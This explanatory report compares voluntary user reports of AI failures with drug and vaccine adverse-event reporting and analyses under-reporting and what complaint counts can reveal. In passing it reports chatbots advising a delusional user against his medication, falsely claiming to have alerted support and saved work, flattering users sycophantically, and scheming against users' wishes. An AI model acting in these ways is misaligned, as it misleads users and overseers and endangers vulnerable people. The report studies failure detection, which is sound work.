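# What voluntary user reports can and cannot reveal about failures of deployed AI models

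## What is a voluntary user report, and why compare it with drug safety reporting?

A voluntary user report is a statement that an AI model's user chooses to make about something that went wrong. It may be a comment typed into the product, a post on social media or a formal complaint to a government agency. A failure here means an output or action of a released model that is wrong, harmful or contrary to its stated design, whether or not anyone notices. Developers test models before release, but tests cover only a small fraction of what millions of people will later ask, so user reports are one of the few sources of information about how models fail in ordinary use. Drug regulators have worked with the same kind of evidence since the 1960s.

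In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection. Her son was having a delusional breakdown, and she said the chatbot ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had found no telephone number for ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Journalists obtained the complaint through a freedom of information request and published it in Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation*.

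The complaint establishes little more than that a mother made this allegation to an agency. Gizmodo could not verify any of the complaints it received because the FTC had blacked out personal details. An outside reader cannot see what the son typed or what ChatGPT answered, or tell whether his breakdown began before the conversations. One case also doesn't show how many others there are. But the complaint describes a specific, dangerous kind of answer that an investigator could look for in OpenAI's records or try to reproduce. It also gives people a reason to test whether a chatbot talks psychotic users out of their medication, which they may not have thought to do before.

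### Where reports come from

Most user feedback, which consists of ratings and voluntary reports, starts inside the product. Chatbots commonly place thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and pressing either one gives a rating. A rating takes a second and points the developer to a particular answer, but a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user objected to a false statement, an unwanted refusal or an irritating tone. A free-text comment can supply the reason. Users also correct the model in the chat by typing that a date is wrong or that the code does not run. They do this to get a better answer and may not think of it as reporting, so developers have to look for these corrections to use them as evidence.

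People outside the company can read public posts. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, treat these posts as informal reports. They cite an analysis of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support appeared to increase substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They add that nobody can estimate the absolute prevalence of these uses from such posts without data on actual usage.

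Complaints to agencies are much rarer. Gizmodo's request covered about a year and produced 93 complaints about ChatGPT, when OpenAI counted about 700 million weekly users. Some concerned subscriptions that were hard to cancel or scammers with fake ChatGPT sites, which are not failures of the model. Others described a dog that fell ill after bad feeding advice and skin burned after bad instructions for cleaning a washing machine. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a later records request that turned up about 200 complaints against AI companies including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The complaints were in a database meant to guide law enforcement, but it is hard to know how much weight they carry there. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was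 investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. The FTC's spokesperson declined to say more, and it is unknown whether complaints from the public played any part.

Dai and colleagues point out that a typical entry in an AI incident database is a news event that involved some AI system somewhere. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers its entries by scraping headlines. One entry in the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, concerns police in New Orleans who used facial recognition software that the city had banned. The harm came from the decision to use the software, and the entry doesn't show how often the software misidentified faces. Another entry is a news article on chatbots and delusions, in which a woman tells journalists about her sister, who has schizophrenia. A relative, a reporter and an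 editor each chose what to keep of the sister's experience before it reached a researcher. Researchers can use these databases to count news events by type and severity, but they would need a different source to count individual experiences with one system.

### How drug regulators collect suspicions

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea around 1960, left thousands of children with malformed limbs. A doctor who delivered one of these children had no easy way to learn that colleagues elsewhere had seen the same thing. Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 to give early warning of such hazards, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum* from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme. It was meant to collect scattered suspicions in one place so that someone could notice similar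 cases.

At first only doctors could report. The scheme later opened to nurses, pharmacists, dentists, coroners and others, and in 2005 to patients and carers, according to the health education site Testing Treatments. The *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* had recommended that last step because patients may notice things that otherwise go unreported. Drug companies also send reports. MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* says that reporters need only a suspicion, not proof of cause. The agency asks for all serious suspected reactions to established medicines, and for every suspected reaction, however mild, to new medicines under additional monitoring, which carry a black triangle on the leaflet.

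*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, traces drug safety reporting in the United States to Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested medicine that killed more than 100 people and led Congress in 1938 to require evidence of safety before sale. Amendments in 1962 then required companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The resulting drug database, FAERS, takes mandatory reports from manufacturers and voluntary ones from health professionals and consumers. In March 2026 the FDA folded FAERS into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA says it had previously processed about 6 million reports a year across seven separate databases.

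Vaccines have had their own reporting system, VAERS, since 1990. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run it jointly, and AEMS now also displays its data. Anyone may submit a report. Gailmard and colleagues class VAERS as voluntary apart from some emergency duties, but *About VAERS*, from the US health department (HHS), says that health professionals must report certain events and manufacturers must report every adverse event that comes to their attention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar division across industries, with reporting required for businesses and optional for the public.

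Regulators investigate reports before drawing conclusions from them. VAERS staff try to get further information on serious cases, and scientists look for patterns across reports. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* calls a pattern, or an unusually high number of reports about one vaccine, a signal. A signal justifies an investigation but does not alone establish a cause or a rate. Scientists may investigate those using another source, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the medical records of a defined population. This is active surveillance, in which researchers look for harm in a known group without waiting for reports. According to CDC, most events reported to VAERS turn out on investigation to have no association with vaccination.

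The system also accepts false reports. HHS's *What is VAERS and what does it do* mentions a man whose false report would still be in the database if he had not removed it himself. More often, the event is real but its cause is uncertain. The FDA warns that an event in AEMS data may have been caused by the underlying disease and not by the drug. The Utah complaint has the same problem, since a delusional person might come to distrust his parents and his pills even without a chatbot.

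### Why a count is not a rate

The FDA also warns that nobody can use the reports to estimate how often an event occurs. The reason is arithmetic. Let N be the number of uses, f the share of uses that end in a failure, and r the reporting rate, which is the share of failures that lead to a report. If every report is true and nobody reports the same failure twice, the expected number of reports R is

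R = N × f × r

N is the denominator, the number of uses among which the failures occurred. Someone reading complaints sees only R but usually wants to know f. Three invented assistants show how much R and f can differ.

| | Uses (N) | Failure rate (f) | Failures | Reporting rate (r) | Reports (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Assistant B | 50,000 | 1% | 500 | 2% | 10 |
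| Assistant C | 50,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 10% | 10 |

B fails five times as often per use as A, but A has four times as many reports because it has more users. Dividing reports by uses corrects this comparison, but not the one between B and C, which have the same number of uses and reports even though B fails five times as often. C's users are more likely to report failures. Comparing failure rates therefore requires knowing both the number of uses and the reporting rates, or having good reason to think the reporting rates are equal.

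Real reporting systems often don't know how many people received a product or what share of suspected side effects gets reported. CDC usually does not know how many people received a given vaccine, though the COVID-19 campaign was an exception. The reporting rate can also change while a product's safety stays the same. In October 2026 the US health department announced reimbursements for doctors who report suspected side effects, as part of a plan described in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). If the payments work, reports will rise even if the vaccines are as safe as before. Published totals for the Yellow Card scheme also differ. Testing Treatments gives more than 20,000 reports a year, while Cave, in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*, gives around 60,000 in an average year. Her figure includes reports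 on medical devices, and the difference between the totals does not mean that harm tripled.

The same goes for ChatGPT. Ninety-three complaints against 700 million weekly users comes to roughly one complaint a year for every 7.5 million users, but this low rate doesn't show that failures are rare. It counts billing disputes along with dangerous advice, compares complaints to a US agency with users worldwide, and depends on how many people with a grievance think to write to the FTC.

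### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Drug trials and pre-release tests of AI models are both too small to detect rare harms reliably. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26 percent chance of including even one case, and a single case would probably be taken for coincidence. For a chatbot with 700 million weekly users, a failure that affected one user in a million each week would reach about 700 people a week. A test with 10,000 simulated users, even perfectly realistic ones, would have about a 1 percent chance of producing it once. Gailmard and colleagues add that many AI risks depend on the setting in which people use the model, so some become visible only after release. In both fields, products go into wide use after limited testing, and some of the information about rare harms comes from people who choose to report them.

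The comparison is weaker when it comes to identifying the product a report is about. A licensed drug keeps its composition, and VAERS staff can check whether reports cluster in one manufacturing lot. AI developers revise models under an unchanged product name and sometimes without notice, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew about a week later. One unusually exact complaint in Gizmodo's collection, from a user in Washington state, describes 71 exchanges with GPT-4-turbo over about 57 minutes on 11 April 2025. Yet Dai and colleagues give GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model that month. The user may have selected another model or may have been mistaken about the name, and we can't tell which from the complaint. If chatbots carried the black triangle used for new medicines, one that changes every few months would always carry it.

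A chatbot also has no prescriber. A doctor who files a Yellow Card often knows the patient's history and has some idea of what else could explain the symptoms. With a chatbot, usually the user alone judges that something went wrong, sometimes while in the state of mind that the complaint is about. At least three of the complaints that Gizmodo printed rest partly on ChatGPT output that reads like an admission, for instance that its makers had programmed it to deceive users. Such output is weak evidence because models tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, a tendency called sycophancy. Some AI products do have a professional between the product and the person it affects. Dai and colleagues discuss a hospital system that collects clinicians' notes on the errors of an AI tool for writing up medical appointments, and those notes are much closer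 to doctors' reports about drugs.

AI developers have a large advantage over drug companies, which do not observe how patients use their drugs. A developer that runs its own chatbot often holds the full log of use. Another of the complaints, from Pennsylvania, is about a user whom ChatGPT repeatedly told that it had alerted human support staff and saved the user's work, when it had done neither. OpenAI could in principle check that story against the conversation and its support records, then search other conversations for the same false claim and count the total number of uses. Dai and colleagues note that an outside body has almost nothing beyond the report itself. But a developer that collects reports on its own product can choose to ignore them. Developers' logs also have gaps, because people can run some models on their own computers and some customers' contracts restrict what a developer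 may keep.

Finally, user feedback on an AI model can change the model itself, whereas a Yellow Card report doesn't change a drug's chemistry. Developers may turn users' ratings into a reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to increase. If complaints then fall, the new version could be failing less often in the way users disliked, or it could have learned to give answers that users rate well whether or not they are right.

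## Which failures do user reports catch, and which do they miss?

User reports work best when the user can see that something went wrong, the same thing rarely happens to people who don't use the product, it happens soon after use, and something connects it to the product. Two medicines that reached the US market within a year of each other show how much these conditions matter. Fifteen reports were enough to stop use of the vaccine RotaShield, but tens of millions of people took the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) before its maker withdrew it because it caused heart attacks.

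### RotaShield: a rare injury within days

In August 1998 the US licensed RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the vaccine's label mentioned intussusception and included a request that doctors report any cases to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS).

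By early June 1999 VAERS had received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with four after all other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. The investigation described in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) began on 27 May, after nine reports. By 7 July there were 15, and 12 of those infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Thirteen of the 15 had received other vaccines at the same time, so timing alone could not single out RotaShield, which stood out because there were almost no such reports about other vaccines.

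CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* shows that the number of reports was no higher than expected by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and counting one week after each dose gives roughly 28,800 infant-years. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 infant-years. At that rate, about 15 cases would have occurred in the week after a dose even if the vaccine were harmless, and VAERS had 12. CDC was still concerned because VAERS misses many cases and because so many of the reported illnesses fell in the first week. This clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, since doctors more readily suspect a vaccine given four days ago than one given two months ago.

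CDC therefore turned to data that did not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. At Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in Northern California, the rate of intussusception was 314 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose, compared with 45 among infants who never had the vaccine. Only three vaccinated infants there had developed it at any time, so this too could have been chance, but early figures from Minnesota were similar. On 16 July CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination. Two larger studies then found that infants were 37 and 30 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after their first dose as unvaccinated infants. The manufacturer recalled RotaShield, and in October the official recommendation to use it ended. CDC estimated that VAERS had missed about half of the cases, but the reports it received still gave warning in time. CDC's *Rotavirus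 Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the added risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants.

### Rofecoxib: a common illness after months

More than 80 million people took the drug rofecoxib between 1999 and September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). Its maker, Merck, withdrew it after a placebo-controlled trial. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* reports 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib, compared with 0.78 on placebo. The two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months.

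A patient can hardly miss a heart attack, but many people who take painkillers for arthritis are at an age when heart attacks are common. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told a hearing that a man aged 65 to 74 has a one-in-50 chance of a heart attack in any year, as HealthDay reported. If users of a product have RR times the risk of non-users, the product causes a share (RR − 1)/RR of the cases among its users. Applied to the two medicines, this gives:

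| | RotaShield | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compared with non-users (RR) | about 30 | 1.92 |
| Share of users' cases that the product caused | 97% | 48% |
| Added cases per 10,000 users | 1 to 2 | 72 a year |
| When the added risk appeared | within days | after 18 months |

Rofecoxib caused far more extra heart attacks per user than RotaShield caused extra cases of intussusception, but few doctors had reason to suspect the drug when a patient had a heart attack. About half of the heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib were due to the drug, whereas about 97% of intussusception cases seen five days after a first dose of RotaShield were due to the vaccine.

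Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed when two kinds of data could have linked rofecoxib to heart attacks. In European health records covering about 30 million people, the link was detectable by the third quarter of 2000. In the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, it reached the threshold for a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. About 93 percent of the heart attacks in that database happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk became public. The analysis of health records did not correct for differences between rofecoxib users and other patients, so the early signal may partly reflect sicker patients. Moslemzadeh and colleagues reduced that problem by comparing patients with themselves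 at earlier times, and concluded that British records could have revealed the risk within two years of launch.

*Reverse translation of adverse event reports* gives a less bleak account of the reports. It found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large proportion of the reactions reported for rofecoxib from 1999 on, and that physicians filed most of the early reports. The choice of search terms may explain part of the disagreement, because Patadia and colleagues list acute and silent heart attacks among their terms but not the plain term "myocardial infarction". A warning from a Merck trial also went unheeded. In 2000, the trial found about five times as many heart attacks on high-dose rofecoxib as on the painkiller naproxen, and the company argued that naproxen protected the heart. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, estimated that rofecoxib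 had caused 88,000 to 139,000 additional cases in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed the estimate at the same hearing.

### Which AI failures meet the conditions

Users can catch a chatbot inventing a court case or a journal article. Anyone who looks for the source will find, often within minutes, that it doesn't exist, and the chat shows that the chatbot supplied it. Burned skin after bad instructions for cleaning a washing machine, the subject of a 2025 complaint to the FTC, is similarly quick and easy to trace. But a user catches a false citation only by checking it. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls a conversation a "confidence trap" when the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, often with real-sounding sources, and the user accepts it.

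An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63 percent of them. In 79 percent of the failures the user gave no sign of a problem, and in 12 percent the failure was plainly visible. The rest were mixed. The 79 percent is partly due to short conversations, since most had only one user message and so gave the user no later chance to object. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem in 50 percent of failures. The definition of failure is also broad and includes plausible answers that miss what the user wanted. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where code that doesn't run exposes the mistake. Answers that quietly missed the user's goal were most typical of creative writing.

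Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate dropped from about 42 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. No user read these new answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a user would have noticed the mistakes.

Dependence on a chatbot is closer to the rofecoxib case. It can build up over months without any one answer that looks wrong, and people also become isolated or delusional for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Dai and colleagues discuss Reddit threads from spring 2025 about people who developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks. A partner may be sure that the chatbot made things worse but have no particular answer to report, and the user may not think anything is wrong.

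Discrimination is a difference in how a system treats people, and a user normally sees only their own treatment. If a chatbot advised women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men, each woman would receive a reasonable-looking figure and see no reason to report it. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts an older case that came to light because a couple shared their finances. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson noticed that his limit on Apple's credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Two strangers given those limits would probably never have discovered the difference.

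Some people are harmed by an AI answer they never saw. The Utah mother who complained to the FTC could report ChatGPT's advice to her son only because she had learned of it. When a clinic uses an AI tool to write up appointments, patients are often less able than she was to discover a mistake. Dai and colleagues give the example of a tool that makes mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A clinician who reads the draft carefully can catch and report the error. If the clinician misses it, the patient may take the wrong dose for weeks and then blame the doctor, the pharmacist or the illness.

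AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps such as searching files and running code, do much of their work out of the user's sight. A false claim to have saved a user's work, as in the Pennsylvania complaint, is discovered when the user looks for the work. A mistake inside a finished product can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose an agent leaves one condition out of a database search, counts some customers twice, and gives the user a neat table with a slightly wrong total. By the time anyone notices, several people and programs may have changed the file, and nobody may remember that an agent produced the number. Such an error can fail all four conditions, since wrong totals in spreadsheets were common long before agents existed.

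### What users find together, and which failures make good posts

A group of users can sometimes establish that a system is failing when no single user could. Shen and colleagues use "everyday algorithm auditing" to mean users detecting, questioning and trying to understand a system's harmful behaviour through ordinary use. It usually starts when one person notices something odd and tells others. The group then suggests explanations and tests them, though some audits end before any testing. If the audit succeeds, the company fixes the problem.

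In Shen and colleagues' best-known example, a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped the preview so that only Madland showed. Other users posted their own test pictures and built on or challenged each other's findings. One bad crop could be an accident, but many tests that vary the faces and their positions can reveal a pattern. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. Users may also know things that testers don't. Shen and colleagues also describe a team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image captioning software, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

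These audits depend on people being able to compare what they saw. Small business owners who suspected the review site Yelp of favouring its advertisers could discuss their evidence on Yelp's own forums. Booking.com users who distrusted its hotel ratings had few ways to reach each other and mostly acted alone. Comparison is even harder with chatbots, because conversations are private unless a user shares them, and the same question can produce a different answer the next time.

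The 15 cases in the study cannot show how often everyday audits succeed, because Shen and colleagues started with high-profile cases they already knew and found more by searching news and social media. An audit that attracted no attention was unlikely to be included. In nine of the 15 cases, a researcher, a programmer or someone else with a professional interest in technology started the audit.

Public posting also affects which failures get reported. Dai and colleagues observe that social media brings out problems that are "amenable to virality". The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was well suited to this because the flattery seemed to affect everyone, a single prompt could produce an absurd example, and a screenshot was funny or alarming without any explanation. Some users invented ridiculous prompts to see how far the praise would go. These posts were good evidence that the model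 could behave this way, but not of how it behaved in normal use.

A screenshot can't show a failure that affects only speakers of one small language, or one that makes sense only after 40 pages of conversation. The Reddit threads on delusions reached national magazines, but as stories about individuals. Dai and colleagues suspect that these stories put less pressure on OpenAI than thousands of similar posts about flattery did. They also give a simpler explanation for the company's quicker response to the flattery. OpenAI could undo an update by restoring the old version, but it had no such quick remedy for delusions that developed over weeks.

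### Do complaints tell developers anything that automated judges miss?

Developers often use a second language model to grade a model's answers. If this automated judge found every failure that users complain about, the complaints would add little beyond a count of annoyed users. Two research groups studied complaints that users type into the conversation, such as a request to label a chart axis that the model left blank, and they disagree about how much these complaints add.

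Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models. They used GPT-4o-mini to find messages expressing dissatisfaction and then to rewrite the model's answer twice, once taking the complaint into account and once starting afresh from the user's question. A separate scoring model compared the two rewrites. On the LMSYS conversations, the rewrite based on the complaint won 48 percent of the comparisons when the scoring model could read the complaint, and 19 percent when it could not.

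Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the rewrites. Training on answers that used the complaints, rather than on fresh answers to the same questions, raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. It lowered scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal for training. Part of the noise came from using GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. In conversations they had labelled by hand, it found about 36 percent of the feedback, and about 61 percent of the messages it flagged were feedback.

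Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, in which they argue that users' complaints are useful and that automated judges fail to recognise the resulting improvement. To get mistakes whose correct answers they knew, they took 500 hard questions with answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model damage each answer in four ways: by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a command that deletes inactive accounts became one that deletes every account. Two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each damaged answer, once with a message explaining the mistake and once without it.

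The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. They tried to exclude complaints about personal taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan. An automated judge checked whether each new answer resolved the complaint. The last column below covers only the cases where the answer written with feedback did so and the other answer did not. A second automated judge compared the answers in each of these pairs and should have preferred the corrected one every time.

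| | Resolved with feedback | Resolved without feedback | Judge preferred the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 53% | 26% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so it did not necessarily choose the faulty answer in the other 66 percent of cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback led the models to change more of the content, while models without it made relatively more style changes, which the judge tended to favor. The judge was also less accurate when the error was harder to fix. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, it picked the right answer in 88 percent of cases whose error it could have fixed without feedback, and in 72 percent of cases where it had needed feedback.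 This may explain Liu and colleagues' result, since they also relied on automated scores.

The evidence is much better for the inserted errors than for the real complaints. Human annotators checked a sample of the automated verdicts on whether an answer had solved the problem. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for the inserted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. The figures of 89 and 70 percent depend on those verdicts, as does the selection of cases for the 34 percent. The automated check also favours answers written with feedback, because it tests whether the answer did what the user wanted, and a user can be wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call it an approximation for this reason. The feedback on the inserted errors was correct by design, so that part of the study shows that an accurate complaint can contain something a judge misses,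 but not how often real complaints are accurate.

Even vague feedback helped the models correct mistakes. In a smaller test with inserted errors, the larger model fixed 86.3 percent without feedback, 89.7 percent when told only that the answer contained a mistake, and 95.6 percent when given a full explanation. The smaller model fixed about 49, 60 and 81 percent under the same conditions. If a user presses thumbs-down because the answer was wrong, the developer learns roughly that the answer contains a mistake, but not what the mistake is.

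## How many failures go unreported, and how can the share be measured?

A failure leads to a report only if the user notices it, blames the model, thinks a report is worth the trouble and finds somewhere to send it. Some users drop out at each step, so the reporting rate r is a product of four probabilities:

r = P(notices) × P(blames the model) × P(thinks a report worthwhile) × P(finds a channel)

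Each probability after the first applies only to failures that got past the previous step. Suppose users notice 300 of 1,000 failures (30 percent) and blame the model for 210 of those (70 percent). They think a report is worthwhile for a quarter of the 210, and they find a way to send one for a fifth of that quarter. The reporting rate is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.2, or about 1 percent, which is ten or eleven reports.

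A simpler form or a more visible button would help only with the last two steps. Even if every user who blamed the model sent a report, this developer would receive reports of only 21 percent of the failures.

Because the probabilities of getting past each step multiply, moderate differences between products at each step can produce a very large difference in their reporting rates. If users of one assistant are a little less than a third as likely as users of another to get past each of the four steps, the first assistant's reporting rate is a hundredth of the second's. A hundred reports could then mean 100,000 failures for the first assistant, at a reporting rate of 0.1 percent, but 1,000 for the second, at 10 percent.

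### Where reports get lost

It is often hard to tell from a conversation whether the user noticed a failure. Among failures in public ChatGPT conversations that drew no visible reaction, Potts and Sudhof found that the most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly stops writing. The user may have spotted the mistake and given up, or may have left satisfied with a wrong answer. The conversation looks the same in both cases, but only a user who spotted the mistake could have reported it.

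Harm that builds up slowly often gets lost at the second step. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that such harm rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. None of the incidents included a child's own account.

People who see a failure may not report it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on X about AI systems that seemed to deceive people or work covertly against their wishes. Professional developers may see this behaviour at work, but confidentiality rules may stop them sharing the transcripts. Less technical users may not realise that the behaviour is unusual, and many people have no X account or no interest in posting. *Scheming in the wild* concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but that nobody can say by how much without AI developers' internal monitoring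 data.

### How much drug reporting systems miss

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured how many drug side effects go unreported. Each study searched intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then calculated the share of those side effects that had not reached a reporting system. The median share was 94 percent.

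The 94 percent is a median, though people often quote it as if it were a constant. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent, which corresponds to reporting rates between 18 and 2 percent. A hundred reports would mean about 560 side effects at the first rate and 5,000 at the second. Multiplying a count of reports by 17, as the median would suggest, could therefore give a badly wrong total for any particular drug.

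Doctors fail to report even side effects that are almost impossible to overlook. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction to medicines in which sheets of skin come away, and hospitals often treat it in burn units. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues) found that Canada's national reporting programme had received 25 reports of the condition for 1995 to 2000. The 14 burn centres that responded to the researchers had admitted 250 patients with it in the same period, which gives a reporting rate of 10 percent. Hospital discharge records gave an estimated 674 cases, which lowers the rate to 4 percent.

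The 4 percent is the less reliable figure. The discharge records contained 4,349 cases under a single code that covered toxic epidermal necrolysis and two related conditions. The researchers assumed that 15.5 percent of these, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis, because that was its share among the reports to the national programme. But if doctors are more likely to report the deadliest of the three conditions, there were fewer than 674 cases, and the share reported was above 4 percent. The 10 percent is too high, because the count of cases missed patients in other wards and any at the eight burn centres that did not answer.

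The lowest reporting rates here come from eye drops. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) is by employees of the company that makes the drops. In a surveillance programme in Peru, the company phoned 246 patients using its glaucoma drops three times over 60 days and recorded 94 side effects, or about 64 per 10,000 daily doses. Over five and a half years, it sold 195 million daily doses in 13 countries and received unprompted reports of 75 side effects. At the rate found in Peru, that means about one side effect in 17,000 was reported, or 0.006 percent. For the company's artificial tears, the figure was 0.004 percent. The true reporting rates are probably higher, since patients don't use every dose sold and the company's files may not include everything that people reported to regulators. The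 phone calls also pick up minor side effects, such as a stinging eye, that patients might not report on their own.

Patients and doctors give different reasons for not reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviews 13 studies of patients. The most common reason, found in ten of them, was that patients did not recognise a side effect or did not know they could report it. The share who gave this reason ranged from 11 to 73 percent. Between 15 and 36 percent were complacent, mostly because they believed only safe drugs reach the market, and between 4 and 17 percent found reporting too much work or kept putting it off. Others thought it was the doctor's job, had already recovered, or had heard nothing back after an earlier report.

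Doctors more often decide that a report would add nothing. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 76 percent of respondents said they had not reported a reaction because it was already well known, 71 percent because it was trivial and 66 percent because they were unsure that the drug had caused it. Chatbot users could easily reason the same way. They might not report an invented source because the problem is well known, a wrong date because it seems too minor, or a bad answer because their own wording may have caused it.

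These surveys are weakest on the first step, noticing a side effect, because someone who never noticed one can't explain why they didn't report it. The surveys also include only people who choose to answer. The response rate was 6 percent in the largest study that Costa and colleagues reviewed, and people who ignore a survey probably don't send many reports either.

### Do people report serious harms more reliably?

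If people reliably reported the worst failures, it would matter less that they ignore the small ones. Hazell and Shakir found mixed evidence of such a pattern in the reporting of drug side effects. In five studies of general practice, median underreporting was 95 percent for all side effects and 80 percent for the more serious ones, so doctors were about four times as likely to report a serious side effect as they were to report side effects overall. In five hospital studies, however, underreporting of serious side effects was still 95 percent. Across 19 studies that each looked at one serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85 percent.

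More severe and surprising reactions are clearly overrepresented in the eye drop reports. All 94 side effects that the company found by phoning glaucoma patients were mild, whereas 18 of the 75 in unprompted reports were moderate or severe. The product's official description omitted 3 of the 94 side effects found by phone and 19 of the 75 reported unprompted. Eye irritation, which the description mentions, accounted for 81 percent of the side effects found by phone but only 25 percent of those reported unprompted. These figures imply that patients and doctors were about 12 times as likely to report any other side effect as to report eye irritation.

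But reporting rates vary widely even among grave harms. The figures below come from Mittmann and colleagues, from Australian studies that Aung and colleagues review, and from *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020).

| Harm | Setting | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis | Canada, national programme | 4–10% |
| Anaphylaxis after antimicrobial drugs | Several Australian hospitals | 44% |
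| Bowel obstruction after rotavirus vaccine | United States, VAERS | 47% |
| Paralytic polio after oral polio vaccine | United States, VAERS | 68% |
| Severe skin reactions to drugs | One Australian hospital | 72% |

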